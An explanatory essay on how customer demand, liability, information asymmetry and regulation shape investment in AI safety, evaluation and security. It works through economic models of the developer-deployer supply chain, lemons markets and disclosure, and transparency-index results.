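# How buyer demand shapes investment in AI safety, evaluation and security work

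## What buyers pay for when they pay for AI safety

AI safety work means making an AI system do what people intend, finding out what it can and will do, and protecting it from theft and misuse. Some of this work happens because customers choose the safer product, pay more for it, or leave after an accident. Developers and researchers start other work without any customer asking, because they worry about the technology, find the problem interesting or have to obey a law. How much safety work customers pay for depends a good deal on who bears the loss when something goes wrong.

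### One purchase, from developer to traveller

A developer trains a large language model, an AI that generates text in response to text, and sells access to it. Many of the people who use the model never deal with the developer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of competing travel agencies that offer their customers a chatbot to cut costs. Each agency is a deployer, meaning it builds the developer's model into its own business and pays for it by the amount of text or by subscription. The traveller pays the agency for the trip. Both the developer and the agency can spend money on making the chatbot safer. The developer's safety training improves the model for every agency, while an agency that trains the model on its own records improves only its own chatbot.

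Suppose the chatbot shows one customer's passport details to another. The customer whose details leaked is harmed first. The agency also loses if customers leave or a regulator fines it. The developer loses money only if the agency sues, negotiates a lower fee or switches supplier.

Bad advice has much the same effect. In Tsoy's example, a traveller asks the chatbot about cancellation terms, and it gives legal advice it is not qualified to give. The traveller may lose a refund by acting on that advice, and the agency's reputation suffers once people hear what happened.

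Harm to outsiders does not follow this pattern. Suppose a fraudster gets the chatbot to write convincing messages about cancelled flights and sends them to people who have never used the agency. Those people have no business to take elsewhere, so neither the buyer nor the seller of the model loses anything unless a court or regulator penalizes the agency or bad press damages it.

Contracts and liability law determine who bears a loss. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) noted that it was then uncertain who should be responsible for the harm that autonomous systems do to the public. Tsoy assumes that deployers bear all accident costs, because a developer does not fully control how they train and use its model. Real contracts may divide the losses differently. Under this assumption, the developer still has a reason to invest in safety,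 because deployers will pay a higher fee for a model that reduces their losses. This fee is the main route by which deployers' demand reaches developers, but it gives developers no return for preventing accidents that cost deployers nothing.

### Alignment, evaluation and security

Alignment means making a model pursue its intended goals, and customers notice some of this work. The agency gets fewer complaints if its chatbot declines to insult people or give legal advice. Tsoy's analysis concerns properties of this sort, which improve steadily as a company collects more training data. Customers are much less likely to notice research on whether a model would behave as well if it had worked out that nobody was checking, because no booking goes wrong today for lack of that research.

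Evaluation means measuring what a model can and will do. The agency wants to know how often the chatbot misstates the refund terms, and could estimate this by testing it on a thousand past enquiries. The agency has no commercial use for a test of whether the same model could help someone make a pathogen, although the result matters a great deal to the public.

Security means protecting the model and the systems it connects to. Before it signs, the agency will probably ask how the developer keeps one customer's records separate from another's. It is less likely to ask how the developer protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because its chatbot would work just as well after someone stole them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The developer has its own reasons to keep them secret, so it will do some of this work without being asked.

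Customers also differ in what they notice. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sorts the uses from which AI companies hope to earn money into four markets: businesses, consumers, governments and the companies' own internal use (CNAS 2026). It finds that demand for safety and security differs between these markets because the customers' incentives differ. Internal use is unlike the other three because the developer has no outside buyer to satisfy.

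*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some safety work merely replaces effort that more visible warning signs would have prompted anyway. The post exempts work that has little effect on those signs, such as ambitious alignment research and methods for verifying treaties. It also tentatively suggests that commercial incentives are closely connected with avoiding warning signs. If that is right, charitable and public funders displace the least effort by others when they fund work that customers do not notice.

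### Why a customer might not pay for something worth having

Economists call it information asymmetry when the seller knows more about a product's quality than the buyer does. A developer may have seen its model fail in internal tests, while the agency buying the model has seen only a demonstration.

How much this matters depends on when the buyer can judge the product's quality. Buyers can judge a search good before purchase, as they can a model's price and speed. They learn the quality of an experience good by using it, so after a month or two the agency knows whether the chatbot answers booking questions well. With a credence good, they can't tell even after using it. Whether a model has a hidden flaw that a skilled attacker could exploit is a credence quality, because a year without incident could mean either that the model is sound or that nobody has attacked it yet. One chatbot can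 have all three kinds of quality, so it makes little sense to ask whether AI in general is a credence good.

Askell and colleagues compare complex AI models with aviation software, whose safety consumers also cannot directly evaluate. They point out that buyers who cannot assess the risk cannot adjust what they are willing to pay. They add that a company may itself have inaccurate information about how safe its product is, and it will then invest the wrong amount in safety even if its customers would pay for the right amount. Because neural networks' decisions are hard to explain, there is a real possibility that neither the company nor its customers know how safe the product is.

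An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. The fraud victims in the travel example are also outside the transaction. Better information does not solve this problem. An agency that knew exactly how much fraud its chatbot assisted would still have no commercial reason to pay to prevent it if the agency bore none of the cost.

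Nobody can be excluded from a public good, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. A published method for detecting deceptive answers from a model would also qualify, since any developer could use it, including rivals that had paid nothing towards it. This encourages free riding, where each company waits for the others to pay. The paper argues that markets may provide too little AI safety because a company pays for it out of its own profits but can't capture all the benefit.

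That argument fits some safety work better than other work. When the agency trains a model on its own booking records, the agency benefits, so it has good reason to pay. The developer's safety training benefits every agency that subscribes but no others, which makes it what economists call a club good. The public-goods argument is strong for openly published research and for reducing the risk of disasters that would affect everyone.

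### Two meanings of push and pull

Writers on research and funding use "push" and "pull" in two senses that are easy to confuse. In innovation studies, the words describe what starts a piece of research. Technology push means that new knowledge makes something possible and people then look for a use for it. Demand pull means that someone with money wants a problem solved.

In funding policy, "push" and "pull" describe when the funder pays. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, defines push funding as paying for inputs, such as research grants, whether or not a successful innovation follows. Pull funding pays for verified outcomes, through prizes or advance market commitments, which are binding promises to buy a product that does not exist yet. The Market Shaping Accelerator (2023), at the University of Chicago, stresses that such promises also signal to firms that there will be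 demand. Delaney's *AI safety prizes* proposes pull funding for AI safety, with payment after the fact for the research that made the most progress.

Demand pull and pull funding can occur separately. A bank that gives a laboratory a grant to find out why its chatbot leaks account numbers creates demand pull through push funding. A prize for a discovery that nobody had requested is pull funding for work that began with technology push. Evidence that customers steer research therefore doesn't show, on its own, that prizes work.

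### The older argument about demand and invention

Economists have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether demand drives invention. Schmookler (1962), in *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*, treated invention as having a supply, which depended on the number of skilled people and what they knew, and a demand, which depended on economic conditions. He compared American railroad patents with railroad investment and share prices over roughly a century, and found that the three rose and fell together. Share prices reached their all-time high in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912.

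The order matters because inventions might have caused the investment instead. Turning points in patents generally came one to three years after those in investment. Once Schmookler allowed for the delay at the patent office, the two roughly coincided, and he thought it improbable that waves of patents had set off the waves of investment. His findings, which he called tentative, covered four industries: railroads, farming, paper making and petroleum refining. He also granted that many inventions in paper and petroleum had depended on the earlier growth of chemistry.

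Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed a number of studies that had treated demand as the dominant influence on innovation, and judged many of their conclusions invalid. Their main complaint was that most of the studies had used "demand factors" to cover a range of influences that bore little resemblance to market demand as economists define it, which is roughly how much buyers would purchase at each price. They held that supply and demand were both crucial. A reader's summary of the paper on the website AcaWiki adds that demand might well be associated with an invention's commercial success without having much to do with the invention itself.

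Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, also found Schmookler's link in a larger test, but its strength varied a great deal with the kind of invention. Scherer started from 15,112 patents held by 443 American corporations and traced those with identifiable uses to the industries that would use them. Differences in investment accounted for about 54 per cent of the variation in patents on production equipment, compared with 85 to 92 per cent in Schmookler's smaller sample of industries. For patents on industrial materials, measures of demand accounted for only 15 to 20 per cent.

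Railway equipment patents are too different from AI safety for these figures to transfer, but the complaint about definitions still applies. A customer's order, a regulator's fine and a researcher's private worry can all lead a developer to run the same test. Only the order is market demand, and a study that counts all three will find that demand explains nearly everything. People who need safety but are not buying anything do not create market demand either.

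### How much would be enough

Whether buyers bring about enough safety work depends on whose gains and losses count. Tsoy compares what the companies choose for themselves with what would maximise industry profit and with what would maximise "market welfare". Industry profit is the combined profit of the developer and all the deployers, and market welfare adds the benefit consumers get from what they buy. A further standard also counts gains and losses to third parties.

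An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose extra safety training costs a travel agency $100,000. The training saves the agency $60,000 in complaints and fines, and brings in $60,000 of profit from customers who leave rival agencies. Customers gain $20,000 through lower prices, and outsiders lose $50,000 less to fraud.

| Standard | Gains that count | Total | Worth $100,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
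| What suits the buyer (here, the agency) | Savings, profit won from rivals | $120,000 | Yes |
| Industry profit | Savings | $60,000 | No |
| Welfare of market participants | Savings, lower prices | $80,000 | No |
| Welfare once third parties count | Savings, lower prices, less fraud | $130,000 | Yes |

Profit won from rivals counts only in the first row because the rivals lose what the agency gains. The agency buys the training, which leaves the industry as a whole worse off but the public better off. If the agency could win only $30,000 from its rivals, it would not buy the training, even though the training would still be worthwhile for society. A claim that companies invest "too much" or "too little" in safety is therefore meaningless without a stated standard.

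Formal models of the supply chain mostly use the narrower standards. Tsoy's measure of market welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, which is counted only in an appendix. Tsoy also leaves out harm to outsiders and explicitly sets aside catastrophic risks. In the appendix, counting the harm to consumers does not always raise the best level of investment. Safer models cut deployers' costs, so deployers produce more with them, and accidents that training cannot prevent increase with use. If those accidents cause most of the harm, the best level of investment can fall. Presumably the same would hold for harm to outsiders.

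Askell and colleagues use a different standard. They call development responsible if most people would consider the risks tolerable, given their severity, and if the evidence behind the risk estimates is acceptable. The risk of irreversible catastrophe must generally be very low to meet this standard. A developer could pass every test in the table and still fail this one because nobody had evaluated how large the risk was.

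## Economic models of safety investment along the supply chain

A safety measure can be worth far more to society than to the company buying it. Suppose a measure cuts the yearly risk of a serious AI accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and the accident would cost the buyer $10 million and third parties $990 million. On average, the measure saves the buyer $5,000 a year and saves the buyer and third parties combined $500,000. A buyer that cares only about its own losses will therefore pay at most $5,000 a year. If the measure costs $50,000 a year, the buyer will turn it down, even though the total benefit is ten times the price.

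Making the buyer liable for the whole loss would raise the most it would pay for the measure to $500,000, but only if its assets could cover that loss. A buyer with assets of $50 million can lose no more than that, however large the court's award, so it would pay at most $25,000. Such a buyer is judgment-proof, meaning that its assets could not cover the harm it causes, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) calls this the canonical case for compulsory insurance.

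*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this gap in general terms. Each deployer chooses how much effort to spend checking its AI's work, and bears some fraction of the cost to society when it misses a problem. If that fraction is below one, deployers check less than would be best for society, and as it approaches zero they stop checking altogether. In the case above, the fraction is 1 per cent. The fraction tends to be small where harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source" (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

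A deployer also gets an AI model with much of its safety already built in by the developer. How much safety the developer builds in depends on what deployers will pay, a relationship Tsoy analyzes in detail in an economic model of the supply chain.

### The game in four stages

The base model has one developer and at least two identical deployers, such as the competing travel agencies of the previous section. They act in this order:

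1. The developer decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. The developer negotiates a fee with each deployer separately.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The deployers decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy all of it.

Each company foresees what the others will do later, so Tsoy solves the game backwards, starting with sales. In the negotiations, each pair divides their joint gain from making a deal, taking all the other deals as given. The developer's share of that gain is its bargaining power.

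The AI makes the deployers' work cheaper but causes accidents, which cost them customers and fines. A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

and the rest of the model needs only a few more symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c | A deployer's cost per unit sold, including the cost of accidents |
| a | The part of that cost that would remain after perfect safety training |
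| b | The avoidable accident cost per unit at the model's baseline level of safety |
| k | Safety training added by the deployer, in training examples |
| n | Safety training supplied by the developer, in examples, counting the baseline as one |
| ρ | How well the developer's examples carry over to the deployer's work (between 0 and 1) |
| β | How fast accidents fall as training grows |
| λ, λ_p | Cost of one example to a deployer and to the developer |
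| A | How much profit a deployer loses per unit of extra cost c |
| m | Number of deployers |
| γ | How easily customers can substitute one deployer's product for another's (between 0 and 1) |
| φ | The developer's bargaining power (between 0 and 1) |

The fraction in the formula is the cost of accidents that more training would have prevented. When β is 1, doubling the training halves this cost. Tsoy bases this form on neural scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors shrink as its training data grows. A deployer's own examples count in full because they come from the work the chatbot will do. The developer's examples count for less because they are more general. With ρ = 0.5, 10,000 of them count as much as 100 of the deployer's.

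### What deployers aim for

A deployer adds training until one more example would cost as much as it saves. That gives a target of

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

The deployer adds only as much safety as is needed to make up the difference between what the developer has supplied and the target. If the developer has already reached the target, the deployer adds nothing.

When β = 1, the target is the square root of bA/λ. Suppose avoidable accidents would cost a large travel agency $10 million in profit at the baseline level of safety (bA), and each training example costs it $10 (λ). The target is then 1,000 examples, which cost $10,000 and leave $10,000 of avoidable accident losses. Another 1,000 examples would cost $10,000 more and save only $5,000.

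Competition enters through A. An agency that lowers its costs can sell more cheaply and take customers from its rivals, which is a gain for the agency but not for the industry. To find the target that would maximise industry profit or market welfare, Tsoy replaces A with the value that a cost reduction has by that standard. All three values are multiples of a deployer's sales volume with a perfectly trained model:

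- for the deployer itself, 2(2 + γ(m − 2)) / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1)))
- for industry profit, 2 / (2 + γ(m − 1))
- for market welfare, (3 + γ(m − 1)) / (2 + γ(m − 1))

The table applies these formulas to a market with little competition and a crowded one. Again β = 1, so targets vary with the square root of A.

| Market | A for the deployer | A for industry profit | A for market welfare | Deployers' target |
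|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 deployers, γ = 0.5 | 1.067 | 0.800 | 1.400 | 15% above the industry optimum, 13% below the welfare optimum |
| 10 deployers, γ = 0.8 | 1.522 | 0.217 | 1.109 | 2.6 times the industry optimum, 17% above the welfare optimum |

Deployers always aim above the industry-profit optimum. They aim above the market-welfare optimum only if γ²(m − 1) + γ is greater than 2, which can't happen with two deployers. It takes at least three deployers if γ = 0.8, and at least eight if γ = 0.5. How far deployers aim above the industry-profit optimum depends on β, which nobody has measured for a chatbot's cancellation advice. If β were 0.5, the ten deployers would aim for 3.7 times that optimum instead of 2.6 times.

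Competition usually makes chatbots less safe in absolute terms, although the table may suggest the opposite. If the two markets are otherwise alike, each deployer in the market of ten aims for about 38 per cent less safety training than each deployer in the market of two, because it sells less and has less profit to protect. The deployers in the crowded market overshoot the optimum because the optimum falls even faster than their own target. Tsoy finds that adding deployers always lowers the target. Making their products more alike lowers it at first, then raises it once the products are close substitutes, at a γ of about 0.9 with ten deployers.

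*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) reaches a compatible result for product quality in general. In its model, with one developer and two deployers, policies that push down retail prices shrink the deployers' margins, which gives them less reason to invest in fine-tuning (further training on their own data). These policies help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive, whereas policies that make deployers compete on quality always help consumers. The model does not include accidents, so the result applies to safety only where customers treat safety as part of quality.

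### Why the developer invests too little

The developer's training helps every deployer at once, so it should be good value. Suppose ten agencies like the one above use the same model. The developer's examples cost it 50 cents each, ρ is 0.5, the agencies pay by subscription, and the developer has half the bargaining power. Each agency still wants the equivalent of 1,000 of its own examples, so whatever the developer supplies reduces the data the agencies have to buy at $10 per example.

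| Developer's examples | Cost to developer | Saving to the ten agencies | Net gain to all eleven companies | Net gain to developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | $1,250 | $5,000 | $3,750 | $1,250 |
| 10,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $0 |

The companies would gain the most together from 10,000 examples, but the developer stops at 2,500 because it pays the whole cost and collects half the saving. In Tsoy's formulas, the jointly optimal amount is (mρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ)). The developer's own choice under subscription fees is that amount multiplied by φ^(1/(1−ρ)), which here is 0.5², or a quarter.

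This happens because the developer pays for the training before it negotiates fees. It can't recover that cost by threatening to walk away from one agency, since it would have spent the money even without that agency's business. Before the training, the agencies as a group would be willing to pay for the missing 7,500 examples, which would cost $3,750 and save them $5,000. No agency would do so alone, because its own share of the saving is $500.

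The developer's investment also depends on how it charges. A fee for each token (the unit of text by which developers bill) raises the agency's cost on every sale, so the agency loses customers and there is less profit to share. Under token fees, the developer would invest 22 per cent of the jointly optimal amount in the two-deployer market above and 11 per cent in the ten-deployer market. A developer that charged subscription fees and had all the bargaining power would invest the full amount. In this model, a developer's market power increases its safety spending but leaves the deployers with less of the profit.

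The shortfall does not affect safety in this example. Each agency still reaches its target of 1,000, but it buys 950 examples of its own instead of 900. The result is waste, because ten agencies separately pay for work that the developer could have done once. The developer's decision affects the safety of the finished chatbot only when the developer supplies so much that the deployers add nothing. In that case, weak bargaining power still holds down the developer's investment, but competition among deployers raises what they will pay for safety, so the developer may invest more or less than the industry optimum.

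### Minimum standards, fines and subsidies

A regulator could set a minimum level of safety for the agencies' finished chatbots. In the example, any standard below 1,000 changes nothing, because the agencies already exceed it. A standard of 2,000 makes the chatbots safer and costs each agency $5,000 in profit. Tsoy proves that the developer never invests less in response to such a standard. But a strict enough standard could make deployers give up the AI.

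If a regulator instead required 10,000 examples from the developer, each agency would buy 50 fewer of its own and the finished chatbots would be as safe as before. Ending this duplication would leave the companies together $1,250 better off, although the developer would lose the $1,250 it had been making. To make any chatbot safer, the requirement would have to exceed a million examples, at a cost of $500,000. This threshold depends heavily on how well the developer's training carries over. With ρ = 0.9, it would be about 2,150 examples.

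Fines raise b, and with β = 1 the deployers' training target grows with the square root of b, so quadrupling the cost of an accident only doubles the target. Subsidies lower the cost of data, and halving the deployers' cost per example raises their target by about 41 per cent. A subsidy of 25 cents per example to the developer would lead it to supply the full 10,000 examples, and a tax on the eleven companies could fund the subsidy and still leave them $1,250 better off as a group. But while deployers are still adding their own training, subsidising the developer lowers the cost of safety without increasing the level of safety. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, which no actual audit law can achieve.

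### When a weak standard lowers safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) prove in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a safety standard makes the product less safe if it applies only to the deployer and is set slightly below the level the market would reach anyway.

The model's simplest case has one developer and one deployer, who agree in advance how to divide the revenue. Revenue equals the safety level of the finished product. The developer first brings the product to some safety level, at a cost equal to the square of that level. The deployer then raises the level, at a cost equal to the square of the increase. If they split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 to the safety level, for a total of 0.50, and each makes a profit of 0.1875.

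Suppose a regulator requires the deployer to reach 0.49. With the same equal split, the developer does better by contributing nothing. It saves its whole cost of 0.0625 and gives up only 0.005 in revenue, because the deployer must still bring the product to 0.49. The developer's profit rises to 0.245 and the deployer's falls to 0.0049, barely enough to keep it in the market. Any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect, and at the bottom of that range safety falls by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues also model a case in which the two companies renegotiate the split once they know the standard, choosing the one that maximises their combined profit. The developer then takes about 88 per cent of the revenue and contributes 0.245, the deployer makes no profit, and safety is again 0.49.

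The result holds for every revenue split that gives both sides a share, as long as costs rise with the square of effort. Laufer and colleagues think it extends to steeper cost curves. They also simulated 49,686 games in which the companies choose both safety and performance. Safety fell in the games where the standard was just below the level reached without regulation and applied mainly to the deployer.

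Tsoy finds no such effect mostly because of how a deployer responds when the developer does less. Tsoy's deployers buy data at a constant price and top up to a fixed target, so they fill any gap the developer leaves, with or without a law. A standard below that target therefore gives the developer no new opportunity to do less. In the other model, each further step costs the deployer more than the last, so without a law it adds the same 0.25 whatever it receives. The developer then keeps investing because it fears that cutting its contribution would make the finished product worse and reduce revenue, a fear that a weak standard removes.

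The two papers also differ in when the companies negotiate. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on shares before anyone invests, while in Tsoy's they settle fees after the developer has invested. This difference probably matters less, since safety falls in the first model even when the shares are fixed.

Which economic model fits depends on the kind of safety. An agency that wants its chatbot to stop giving legal advice can probably collect more examples at a steady price, as Tsoy assumes. For a deployer trying to make an AI model resist skilled attackers, each improvement may be harder than the last, and the deployer may be able to do little to make up for what the developer left out. For that work, a weak rule aimed only at deployers looks risky.

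Setting standards for both companies avoids the problem. If the developer in the simple case must reach 0.5 and the deployer 1.0, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25, assuming they still split revenue equally. Both companies would have preferred this outcome even without a law, but neither could trust the other to keep to it. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be one reason some AI companies ask for regulation.

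### Who bears the loss

In Tsoy's base model, the developer has no liability and no reputation to lose. Real developers get blamed when their models misbehave, so the base model probably understates their incentive to invest. An extension makes the developer liable too. If a regulator only divides the existing liability between the two companies, investment and profits stay the same, because the developer passes its part on through higher fees. New liability encourages training by making avoidable accidents more expensive. But it also makes accidents that no training can prevent more expensive, which reduces the profitability of the whole business and so discourages training.

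The claim that dividing liability changes nothing appears to conflict with the economics of accident law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the legal economist Steven Shavell for the principle that any party not exposed to a loss will tend to underinvest in preventing it. Tsoy's extension reaches a different result because the two companies negotiate the fee and the deployer's safety training together, so they can manage their combined loss whoever formally owes it. Where they cannot write safety effort into a contract, the division of liability should matter again. No contract between a developer and a deployer compensates the stranger whom the chatbot helped to defraud. Shifting a loss from that stranger to either company changes incentives far more than shifting it between the companies.

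The largest omission in the base model is harm that neither company pays for. A second extension adds the harm to consumers that "market welfare" leaves out. The ten deployers in the crowded market aimed 17 per cent above the market-welfare optimum. Suppose training could prevent all the uncompensated harm, so that counting it can only raise the best level of investment. Once that harm exceeds about 41 per cent of the deployers' own avoidable losses, they are investing too little rather than too much. The extension's formula also applies to harm to third parties if that harm grows with sales. In the case that opened this section, third parties lost 99 times as much as the buyer. At that ratio, the ten deployers would aim for about an eighth of the best level, a shortfall much larger than the effects of competition.

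### Several developers, and disasters

In Tsoy's sketch of a market with several developers, deployers pay lower fees because they can switch to a rival, but safety investment doesn't change as long as switching is costly enough that developers keep some profit. Freely downloadable models have the same effect if deployers use them only as a bargaining threat. Deployers that adopt one lose the benefit of the developer's extra training, and the finished product is generally less safe.

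Askell and colleagues expected competition among developers to do more damage because they were considering a race. Careful testing takes time, and a developer that releases later may lose customers, data and scarce researchers to one that releases sooner. The developers in Tsoy's model have no deadline, so they lose nothing by being careful. The racing argument depends on an advantage to being first, which Askell and colleagues granted might not exist in AI, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research.

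Other economists have modelled the race directly, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises several of their results. Armstrong and colleagues showed in 2016 how the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh studied two firms exposed to the same risk of disaster. The firms race indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high, though holding back is harder to sustain when each can hide its capabilities from the other.

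Tsoy's cost formula is also least useful for disasters, which the paper excludes. The formula describes frequent, fairly small errors that become steadily rarer as data accumulates, but no one has many examples of AI catastrophes to train on. A company's losses also stop growing once it is bankrupt, so if a catastrophe would already bankrupt the company, making it ten times worse might not make the company any more willing to prevent it.

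The percentages in this section are calculated from the formulas, using values chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and are not measurements. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and that the case for expecting underinvestment rested on theory and evidence from other industries.

Tsoy, like Laufer and colleagues, also assumes that everyone can see how safe the product is, which matters a great deal for buyer demand. The agency in Tsoy's model knows how much training the developer has done before it negotiates the fee, and it pays more for a safer model. If the agency could not tell whether the developer had trained on 2,500 examples or 10,000, it would offer the same fee for either, and the developer would have no commercial reason to supply even 2,500.

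## What buyers can find out about a model's safety

A travel agency that cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one will sensibly pay no more for either than the two are worth on average, which may not cover the cost of making the safer one. The economist George Akerlof (1970) analysed the consequences of this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"*, using the example of second-hand cars, where owners know which cars keep breaking down (the lemons) and buyers don't.

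### How the safer product leaves the market

Suppose a year's use of a safe model is worth $100,000 to an agency. An unsafe model is worth $60,000, because the agency expects it to cause an extra $40,000 in leaks, refunds and complaints. Supplying one agency costs a developer $85,000 if the model is safe and $50,000 if it is not. Either sale would leave both sides better off, but the safe model creates more value ($15,000) than the unsafe one ($10,000).

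The agencies know that half the models on sale are safe, but not which half. A model picked at random is worth $80,000 to them, so that is the most they will pay. Developers of safe models lose $5,000 on every sale at that price, so they withdraw. Once the agencies realise that only unsafe models are left, they pay at most $60,000. Agencies and developers would both have been happy to trade safe models at $90,000, but no safe models are sold.

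With these numbers, safe models can survive if they make up at least 62.5 per cent of the market, because the average value then covers their cost. *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (Autor, 2004), a set of lecture notes from MIT, gives a harsher case in which nothing sells. Owners value their paintings at anything from nothing to $100,000, spread evenly, and buyers value each painting 50 per cent more than its owner does. At a price of $40,000, only owners who value their paintings below $40,000 will sell. Those paintings are worth $20,000 on average to their owners and $30,000 to buyers, so nobody pays $40,000. The same happens at every other price.

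The problem is worse with AI models than with used cars because a developer chooses how much safety work to do, whereas a used car's owner cannot change whether the car is good or bad. Even if 90 per cent of models were safe and agencies paid $96,000, a developer could drop its safety work, save $35,000 per customer and charge the same price.

Autor lists several private remedies, including warranties, brand names and specialist testers. Suppose each developer promises to repay the extra losses that an unsafe model causes. An unsafe model then costs its developer $90,000 per agency, including $40,000 in claims, while a safe one still costs $85,000. The developer saves money by doing the safety work, and the agency doesn't need to know which model it has bought. But a warranty covers only losses that the agency notices and can trace to the model.

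### When silence gives an unsafe model away

Developers of safe models have a reason to prove that their models are safe. Economists build on this incentive in an argument called unraveling, whose conclusion is the opposite of Akerlof's.

Suppose models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, each developer knows its own score, and the agencies buying the models pay $1,000 per point. If nobody publishes a score, agencies assume the average, 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. Agencies then know that the silent developers are all below 50 and assume 25 for them, so those above 25 publish too. The assumption drops to 12.5, and so on, until only a developer that scored zero has nothing to gain from publishing. Agencies therefore learn every model's score even if no law requires developers to publish it.

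According to Autor, whether a market reaches this outcome or becomes a lemons market depends on whether sellers can disclose quality credibly and how much disclosure costs them. If proving a score costs $10,000, developers with scores below 20 points don't publish. A developer with exactly 20 points would net $10,000 by publishing, which is $20,000 minus the cost of proof. It would get the same amount by staying silent, because agencies pay $10,000 for a model with no published score, based on the average quality of such models. If proof costs more than $50,000, nobody publishes.

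Buyers also have to notice when a seller withholds information, and assume the worst. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), which also reports a laboratory experiment with a lemons market, reviews evidence that sellers often prevent this by disclosing selectively, delaying or burying bad news, and making information hard to follow. When nutrition labels were voluntary, makers of healthier foods tended to print them and makers of less healthy ones often did not. Compulsory labels then changed what people bought, which would have been unlikely if shoppers had already treated a missing label as a bad sign.

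Selective disclosure is especially easy for an AI developer that has many test results. If a developer has only one score and doesn't publish it, buyers can draw conclusions from its absence. But a developer with twenty results can publish the best twelve, and a buyer who doesn't know about the other eight can't tell that anything is missing.

### Security that buyers cannot see

Buyers of computer security faced this problem long before AI. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that insecurity owes at least as much to bad incentives as to technical difficulty. He used the lemons argument to explain why bad security products tended to drive out good ones even in fairly competitive markets. In a later talk, he gave the example of encryption products, where buyers cannot tell a good one from a not so good one, according to an attendee's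 notes published as *The Economics of Security* (2012).

Even a truthful report of extensive testing may not show a buyer whether a product would withstand an attack. Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, or 1 per cent of the total, so there is a 99 per cent chance that the attacker's bug is not among them. Anderson's own figures for the defender are 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, which would take 100 million hours, but even then there is a 90 per cent chance that the defender has missed the attacker's bug.

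Anderson's evidence on bank fraud suggests that security can improve even when buyers cannot judge it. In the United States, when a customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security. Customers in all four countries presumably could not inspect their banks' systems, so American banks probably did better because they bore the losses. However, four countries are a small sample, and their banks no doubt differed in other ways.

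The 2010 blog post *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* disputes the comparison with Akerlof's market for lemons. Akerlof's sellers know what they are selling, but the post argues that security sellers are as ill-informed as buyers, and calls the result a "Market for Silver Bullets". It cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. The survey covered companies that use security products, so it shows ignorance among buyers more than among sellers, and the post concedes that it does not decide between the two theories.

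The disagreement matters for AI because the remedies differ. If developers know how safe their models are, disclosure rules and warranties can help. If they don't, unraveling cannot begin until somebody works out how to measure safety. Anderson and Moore similarly argued that managing security risks better requires measuring them better first. Askell and colleagues thought that AI developers might not know how safe their models are.

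### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers a rough check on whether unraveling happens in AI. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public material with the help of an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. The companies could then respond, and the process raised scores by almost ten points on average.

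The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The 2024 average was 58, but the two averages are not directly comparable because the researchers made many criteria stricter, kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, and received reports from half as many companies as in 2024. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) notes that the score measures what a company discloses, not how good its model is.

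The results on testing and security bear most directly on what a buyer can learn about safety.

| What the developer discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Security measures against theft of the model's weights | 8 |
| Outside parties it contracted to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
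| Code and prompts that let others repeat its risk tests | 1 |
| Overlap between its training data and the test questions | 0 |

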